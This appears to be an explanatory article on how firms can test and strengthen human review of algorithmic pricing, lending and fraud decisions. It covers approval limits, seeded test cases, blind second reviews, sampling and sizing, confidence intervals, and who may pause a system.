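Feedback on past overrides is useful only if it compares them fairly with the system's prices. If a manager raises the price of a coat and a cold week follows, the coat may sell well despite the increase, so showing managers only the sales before and after each override would often mislead them. The firm can instead compare the coat with similar coats that kept the system's price, or block a few overrides at random, as Zalando did.

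### Does the old price or the new one stand during approval?

Whether people improve an algorithm's price should depend on whether the firm can undo a mistake. A hotel can change tomorrow's room price again this afternoon, so keeping an outdated price for weeks is usually riskier than setting a wrong one. Zara could lower its clearance prices during the sale but never raise them again, so cutting a price too far was riskier than keeping the old one for a few more days.

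A new price can also be absurd. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing software that once listed thousands of products at a penny, costing many small sellers up to £100,000. A sensible compromise, which Garcia and colleagues note some companies use, is to let the algorithm change prices within a set range and require a person to approve anything outside it.

Reviewing only the price changes that fall outside set limits can remove most of the work. If a shop has 1,000 price changes a week and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours. If 95% fall within the limits, reviewing the other 50 takes a little over eight hours. But the limits should cover the total change over time as well as each step. With only a weekly limit of 10%, five weekly cuts of 10% would take a £40 jacket to under £24 without anyone reviewing the price.

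For prices that need approval, the deadline should come before the next scheduled price change. An approval that arrives on the sixth day of a weekly cycle affects only one day of sales, and the forecast behind it may be out of date. If nobody decides in time, the firm could keep the old price and generate a new recommendation. It should also record the missed deadline, as with expired fraud alerts.

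Batch approval, which Zalando uses, also saves time, but a batch's average discount can hide serious errors. If 990 products have a discount of 19.5% and ten have a discount of 70%, the average is about 20%, which may be what the manager expected. The approval screen should therefore list the largest changes separately, along with any product that would sell below cost.

### Why can similar customers pay different prices?

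Staff who set prices one customer at a time can charge more to people who are unlikely to bargain or look elsewhere, which may be one way a sales force raises profits. In car lending, a dealer often arranges the loan and may be able to add a markup to the lender's rate. Two borrowers who are equally likely to repay can then pay different rates because one knows less about loans. On a $20,000 loan over five years, a rate of 8% instead of 6% adds about $1,130 in interest.

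These differences can follow racial lines even if no dealer intends it. In 2013, US authorities ordered the car lender Ally to pay $98 million over dealers' markups. The authorities found that Black borrowers had paid about 0.29 percentage points more than white borrowers for reasons unrelated to credit risk, and Hispanic borrowers about 0.20 points more. They had to estimate borrowers' race from names and addresses, and industry critics argued that this overstated the gap.

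A lender can require staff to record a reason whenever they depart from the standard rate. This makes arbitrary changes harder to defend. It also lets an auditor check the reason against the evidence, such as a rival lender's written offer, and find employees who give one kind of customer far more discounts than their colleagues do.

The recorded reasons for discounts don't show who should have received one but didn't. Suppose two groets each contain 100 borrowers, all of whom could get a cheaper offer elsewhere. In one group, 60 people ask the lender to match that offer and receive a reduction of one percentage point, while in the other only 30 do. Every reduction has a true and reasonable explanation, but the second group pays 0.3 points more on average, about the same as the gap found for Black borrowers at Ally.

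To find that gap, the lender has to compare the final rates of all similar borrowers, including those whose rate nobody changed. It can then narrow the range in which staff may set rates, or automatically offer the reduction to everyone who qualifies. Removing staff discretion would stop employees from treating similar borrowers differently, but a central system that maximises profit may learn to consistently charge more to people who rarely shop around.

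## How can a firm tell whether its reviews are real?

The override rates, review times and yields that a firm already collects describe what reviewers did, but they don't show which mistakes reviewers let through. A lender that checks only the rates its staff changed will likewise miss mistakes in the rates they left alone. To find such mistakes, a firm has to test reviewers on cases whose answers it knows, or have somebody else check their decisions.

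### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams at a bank each review 1,000 account freezes proposed by a system, 50 of which are wrong. Each team overrides 4% of the proposals.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 40 | 40 |
| Wrongful freezes stopped | 35 | 10 |
| Correct freezes cancelled by mistake | 5 | 30 |
| Share of the system's mistakes caught | 70% | 20% |
| Mistakes remaining after review | 20 | 70 |

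Without review there would have been 50 mistakes, so Team B made the results worse. That can easily happen. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. The data protection regulator for the EU's own institutions (EDPS, 2025) describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean that officers deferred to the system too readily or that its recommendations were right about 95% of the time.

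*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides an imperfect machine isn't reviewing. That is too strict when errors are rare and the reviewer has seen few cases. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer who sees 200 cases has an 82% chance of finding nothing to override. A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections.

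Review times and yield have similar weaknesses. A team may clear its queue quickly because its analysts are skilled or because they have stopped reading the alerts. A yield of 90% means that most reviewed alerts were real, but it doesn't measure the fraud that never triggered an alert.

Averages can also hide that reviewers take more care over one outcome than another. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who consider high-scoring candidates carefully but reject low-scoring ones with a click. A fraud team could likewise review refusals carefully and approve everything else unread, so a firm should measure reviews of refusals and approvals separately.

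### What would a better test cost?

Four tests give much stronger evidence. The table assumes that each review takes six minutes, so 1,000 alerts are 100 hours of work.

| Test | What it measures | Reviewers' time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases, equal to 2% of alerts | Share of known mistakes that reviewers catch | 2 hours per 1,000 alerts | Reviewers recognise the test cases |
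| Blind second review of 5% of decisions | Whether two people reach the same answer | 5 hours per 1,000 alerts | Both people make the same mistake |
| Random sample of 300 automatic decisions | Errors in cases that nobody reviewed | 30 hours per sample | The sample misses rare errors |
| No advice shown in 5% of cases | How the system's advice changes decisions | 50 minutes per 1,000 alerts, if these reviews take a minute longer | Few of the cases contain a system mistake |

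### Seeding the queue

To make a seeded case, a quality team starts with a closed case whose outcome is certain, such as a freeze that the bank reversed after the customer proved the payments were legitimate. The team changes the names, dates and amounts, attaches the system's wrong recommendation and puts the case in the queue as if it had just arrived. Software keeps the decision from affecting a real account. Afterwards, the team tells the reviewer the answer. The team also needs seeded cases in which the system is right. Otherwise, a reviewer who overrode every recommendation would score 100%.

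Data protection regulators recommend similar tests, called mystery shopping. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) suggests introducing misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice. The ICO's *Human review* also lists mystery shopping as an option.

Airports have the most experience with seeding. Their X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The screeners' scores on these images predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that testers tried to carry through security. No one seems to have checked whether scores on seeded fraud cases predict real performance in the same way.

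The test images are not always convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. By those ratings, 34% of the airport's test images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot bad editing could score well without getting better at finding guns.

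A forensic laboratory in Houston had fewer problems of this kind. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that analysts completed 901 test cases in just over three years and recognised only 51 as tests. The clues included handwriting that was too neat for a police officer and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. In a bank, a customer with no history or a phone number that nobody answers might reveal the test.

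The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts who spot a test must explain how they recognised it, which helps the quality team improve the next one. A bank could do the same, and should leave the tests its reviewers recognise out of its results. Announcing the tests would be easier but less informative, since *Blind testing in firearms* warns that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

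Hundl and colleagues judged all 901 results satisfactory, which is reassuring about the laboratory but doesn't show who needs help. Making convincing test cases also takes much longer than reviewing them. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff for such a programme.

### What does 54 out of 60 mean?

A reviewer who catches 54 of 60 seeded mistakes has a detection rate of 90%, but luck affects such a small sample. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is

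(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.9), *n* is the number of cases (60) and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 80% to 95%.

A colleague who catches 48 of 60 has a rate of 80% and an interval of 68% to 88%. The two reviewers may be equally good, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The firm would need about 200 seeded mistakes for each person to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 90% and 80%.

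Rankings are even less reliable. If 12 reviewers would each catch 90% of mistakes in the long run, and each sees 60 seeded mistakes, there is a 60% chance that at least one will catch 50 or fewer. A manager who retrains the lowest scorer every quarter will often be responding to bad luck.

Buser and colleagues found that about 100 seeded images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners caught fewer than 90% of the images on average. This means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. The researchers consider that enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score has consequences for the screener. By the formula they use, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 images, and 0.9 about 390. A fraud team would need its own figures, because reliability depends on how much its reviewers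 differ.

The reviewer described earlier, whose cases take six minutes each, can handle at most 43 a day. If the firm adds seeded mistakes equal to 2% of that caseload, the reviewer will see close to 60 of them in a quarter and need about 20 months to reach 390. By then the reviewer, the model and the criminals' methods may all have changed. At the same rate, an analyst who handles 300 short alerts a day would reach 390 in about three months.

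It therefore makes sense for most teams to combine their reviewers' results. Twelve reviewers with 60 seeded mistakes each have 720 in a quarter, and if they catch 90%, the interval narrows to 88–92%. The firm can check the team's catch rate every month, and every quarter it can compare the rates for scams and account takeovers, or for busy and quiet hours. It should seed mistakes in busy hours too, because reviewers are most likely to rush then. After a major change to the model or the screen, it should start a new count, because the older results come from a different job.

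### Asking for a second opinion

In a blind second review, a colleague decides a random sample of closed cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision or notes. The colleague must see only the evidence available at the time of the first review, because a later complaint from the customer would reveal the answer. A third person settles any disagreement.

Hiding the first answer from the second reviewer matters because people tend to go along with an answer they have seen. At the Houston laboratory, a second firearms examiner normally sees the first one's conclusions. The laboratory hid them in 40 cases, and the examiners initially disagreed in eight. They resolved all eight by discussion.

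The percentage of agreement can overstate how consistent reviewers are. The analysts at the 2019 merchant approved about 82% of alerts. Two people who each approved 82% at random would agree 70% of the time, so an agreement rate of 85% would be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Agreement between two analysts doesn't prove that the decision was right. If both rely on the same signals as the model, they will probably miss the same frauds. A second review is better at finding unclear rules and careless work than at finding a blind spot the whole team shares. For serious decisions, such as withdrawing someone's funds, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for more than one person to review independently.

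### Checking what the system decided alone

A random sample of automatic decisions can reveal mistakes that never reached a reviewer, as U.S. Bank's tests below its alert threshold did. If 300 randomly chosen decisions contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

A firm should choose the error rate it needs to detect and calculate its sample size from that, rather than review a fixed percentage of decisions. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate. Ten per cent of 500 decisions is only 50, and finding no errors in 50 can't rule out an error rate of 5%. Ten per cent of 100,000 is 10,000, which would take 1,000 hours to review. In *Human review*, the ICO asks firms to write down their sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rate.

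The firm can learn more from the same hours of auditing by checking a larger share of the cases where errors are likely, as long as it then weights the results by the size of each group. Suppose the system approves 9,000 payments with low scores and 1,000 with scores just below the review band. Auditors check 150 from each group and find one error among the low scores and 15 near the band. The estimated total is 60 errors in the first group and 100 in the second, or 1.6% of all payments. Dividing the 16 errors by the 300 checks would give 5.3%, more than three times the weighted estimate.

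EDPS points out that sampling usually finds harm only after it has happened, and does nothing for customers outside the sample. Sampling can also miss harm to small groups. If 1% of customers have a particular kind of account, a sample of 300 will contain only about three of them.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests adding some randomly chosen unflagged cases to the ordinary queue. Reviewers then can't assume that every case is suspicious. But if they wrongly refuse 3% of honest payments, they will block about nine for every 300 cases added, so a colleague should confirm any refusal.

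### Taking the advice away

The last test compares decisions made with and without the system's advice. The firm hides the score and recommendation throughout the review of a random share of cases, then waits until it knows the right answers. The table shows invented results for a system that is right 95% of the time.

| Who decides | Correct when the system is right | Correct when the system is wrong | Correct overall |
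|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Reviewers without advice | 80% | 60% | 79% |
| Reviewers with advice | 95% | 35% | 92% |

Seeing the system's advice makes these reviewers more accurate overall, but they catch far fewer of the system's mistakes than they do without it. Even with the advice, they are less accurate than the system alone. In 1,000 cases, they correct about 18 of the system's 50 mistakes and add about 48 of their own. The review is worth having only if correcting a mistake saves at least 2.7 times what a new one costs, before counting the reviewers' wages.

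If the system is wrong 5% of the time, 50 cases shown without advice would include only two or three of its mistakes. The firm can get an answer sooner by using seeded cases, showing the wrong recommendation in half of them and no recommendation in the rest. Reviewers may take more care when they notice the advice is missing, which would make the advice seem more influential than it is. Cases without advice also give reviewers practice at deciding unaided, a skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn can fade with heavy use of AI.

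EDPS describes an experiment of this kind that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw no recommendations, while others saw recommendations from either an ordinary AI system or one designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers like these would be a weak safeguard against a biased system, even if they read each case carefully.

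### What should the firm record?

All of these tests need a record of what happened in each review. The table sets out a minimum record, using the earlier £4,800 payment to a builder as an example. The reviewer opened the alert at 10:22, and the deadline was 10:41.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | Recommendation to refuse, two facts to check, one piece of contrary evidence; model and screen versions |
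| How long the case was open | 11 minutes |
| What else the reviewer consulted | Call to the customer, who then rang the builder on a known number |
| Decision | Approved, against the recommendation |
| Reason | "Builder confirmed the new account details by phone." |
| Time left | 8 minutes |

Software can fill in most of this. The time a case was open is only a rough guide to effort, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

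The record may also be used against the firm. Gilfix and Gicqueau warn in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that documented alerts and review decisions may shape disputes over what a bank knew before it released a suspicious payment. A firm that recorded less to avoid this risk would have little evidence that a careful review took place.

### Do written reasons improve decisions?

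Nobody seems to have tested whether writing reasons makes fraud reviewers more accurate, and the closest evidence is mixed. In the experiment on reflective questions described earlier, people who had to answer questions about the AI's advice became better at telling good advice from bad. But the programmers who reviewed AI-written code on GitHub wrote shorter comments as they gained experience, which suggests that explanations can get shorter as reviewing becomes routine.

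Asking for a reason only when a reviewer overrides the system, as many firms will be inclined to do, makes agreeing the quicker choice. The Dutch authority describes employment offices in Poland where a trainer warned staff not to correct an algorithm's results, because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". The staff rarely made corrections. A firm can reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons for a random share of agreements, after the reviewer has chosen.

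If a full sentence takes 20 seconds to write, requiring one every time would add almost 40% to the 51-second reviews at the 2019 merchant. A short menu may be enough for routine cases, with a sentence required only for overrides and the random share of agreements.

An auditor could check whether reasons have become boilerplate by trying to match ten of them to the cases they came from. The auditor could match the reason about the builder to its case, but not "Activity consistent with customer profile", which would fit nearly any approval.

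### When does checking become surveillance?

The same records would let a manager track each reviewer minute by minute. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. A reviewer who expects trouble over every unusual decision has good reason to agree with the system, so monitoring meant to detect uncritical agreement could cause it.

A firm can check its reviews using the case record and test results, without recording keystrokes or filming staff. Most managers need only the team's totals. Reviewers should know what the firm collects and see their own results first. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people overseeing an AI system wanted clear responsibilities and the chance to share experiences with coworkers. A monthly discussion of missed seeded cases could provide both.

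An individual reviewer's score can still justify action if it is based on enough seeded cases. Under EU rules, airport screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues. A bank that did this after 20 or 30 seeded cases would punish many reviewers for bad luck. When a serious mistake gets through, the EDPS checklist calls for investigating the underlying cause instead of looking for someone to blame.

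### Who can stop the system?

Before it runs a test, the firm should decide which results require action and who must take it. The regulators' guidance doesn't set thresholds for fraud or pricing teams, so the ones below are examples.

| Signal | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Team catches less than 86% of seeded mistakes in a month | Reduce caseloads or add staff while looking for the cause | Head of operations |
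| Sample of automatic decisions exceeds the error limit | Pause automatic decisions for that type of case | Head of risk or quality |
| Alerts keep expiring | Bring in more reviewers and drop the least valuable reviews | Shift manager |
| Reviewer sees the same system error several times | Pause the rule responsible | Reviewer, with a manager's confirmation within the hour |

The 86% is based on the team of 12, which sees about 240 seeded mistakes a month and normally catches 90% of them. Chance alone would push its catch rate below 86% in only about one month in 50.

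*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) explains that catching errors depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the reviewer can recognise it and whether the available interventions work. Adding reviewers won't help if the screen leaves out the decisive fact. The EDPS checklist says that if people constantly have to correct a system, the firm should fix it before putting it into use.

The ICO's *Human review* suggests switching to manual review when automatic decisions fall below the agreed standard. This may be impossible at high volume. If the system decides 5,000 cases a day and each takes six minutes to review, the firm would suddenly need more than 100 extra people. A more practical fallback is to pause one type of decision, such as large payments to new recipients, or to return to an earlier model kept ready for this purpose.

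The EDPS checklist says operators should be able to halt the entire system if they suspect a widespread fault, without fear of reprisal. In a payments firm, a mistaken halt could harm thousands of customers, so letting a reviewer pause a single rule is a reasonable compromise. Somebody who isn't judged on volume should decide when to restart the rule. Otherwise, pressure for volume can undermine review, as the EDPS describes in its account of Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments. Managers put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without properly reviewing them.

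The people who run the tests also need some independence. At the Houston laboratory, the quality team is separate from the analysts' sections and reports directly to senior management. A bank could do the same and also require the board's approval to cancel a test. Managers then couldn't end an unwelcome test on their own, the way U.S. Bank ended its below-threshold tests.
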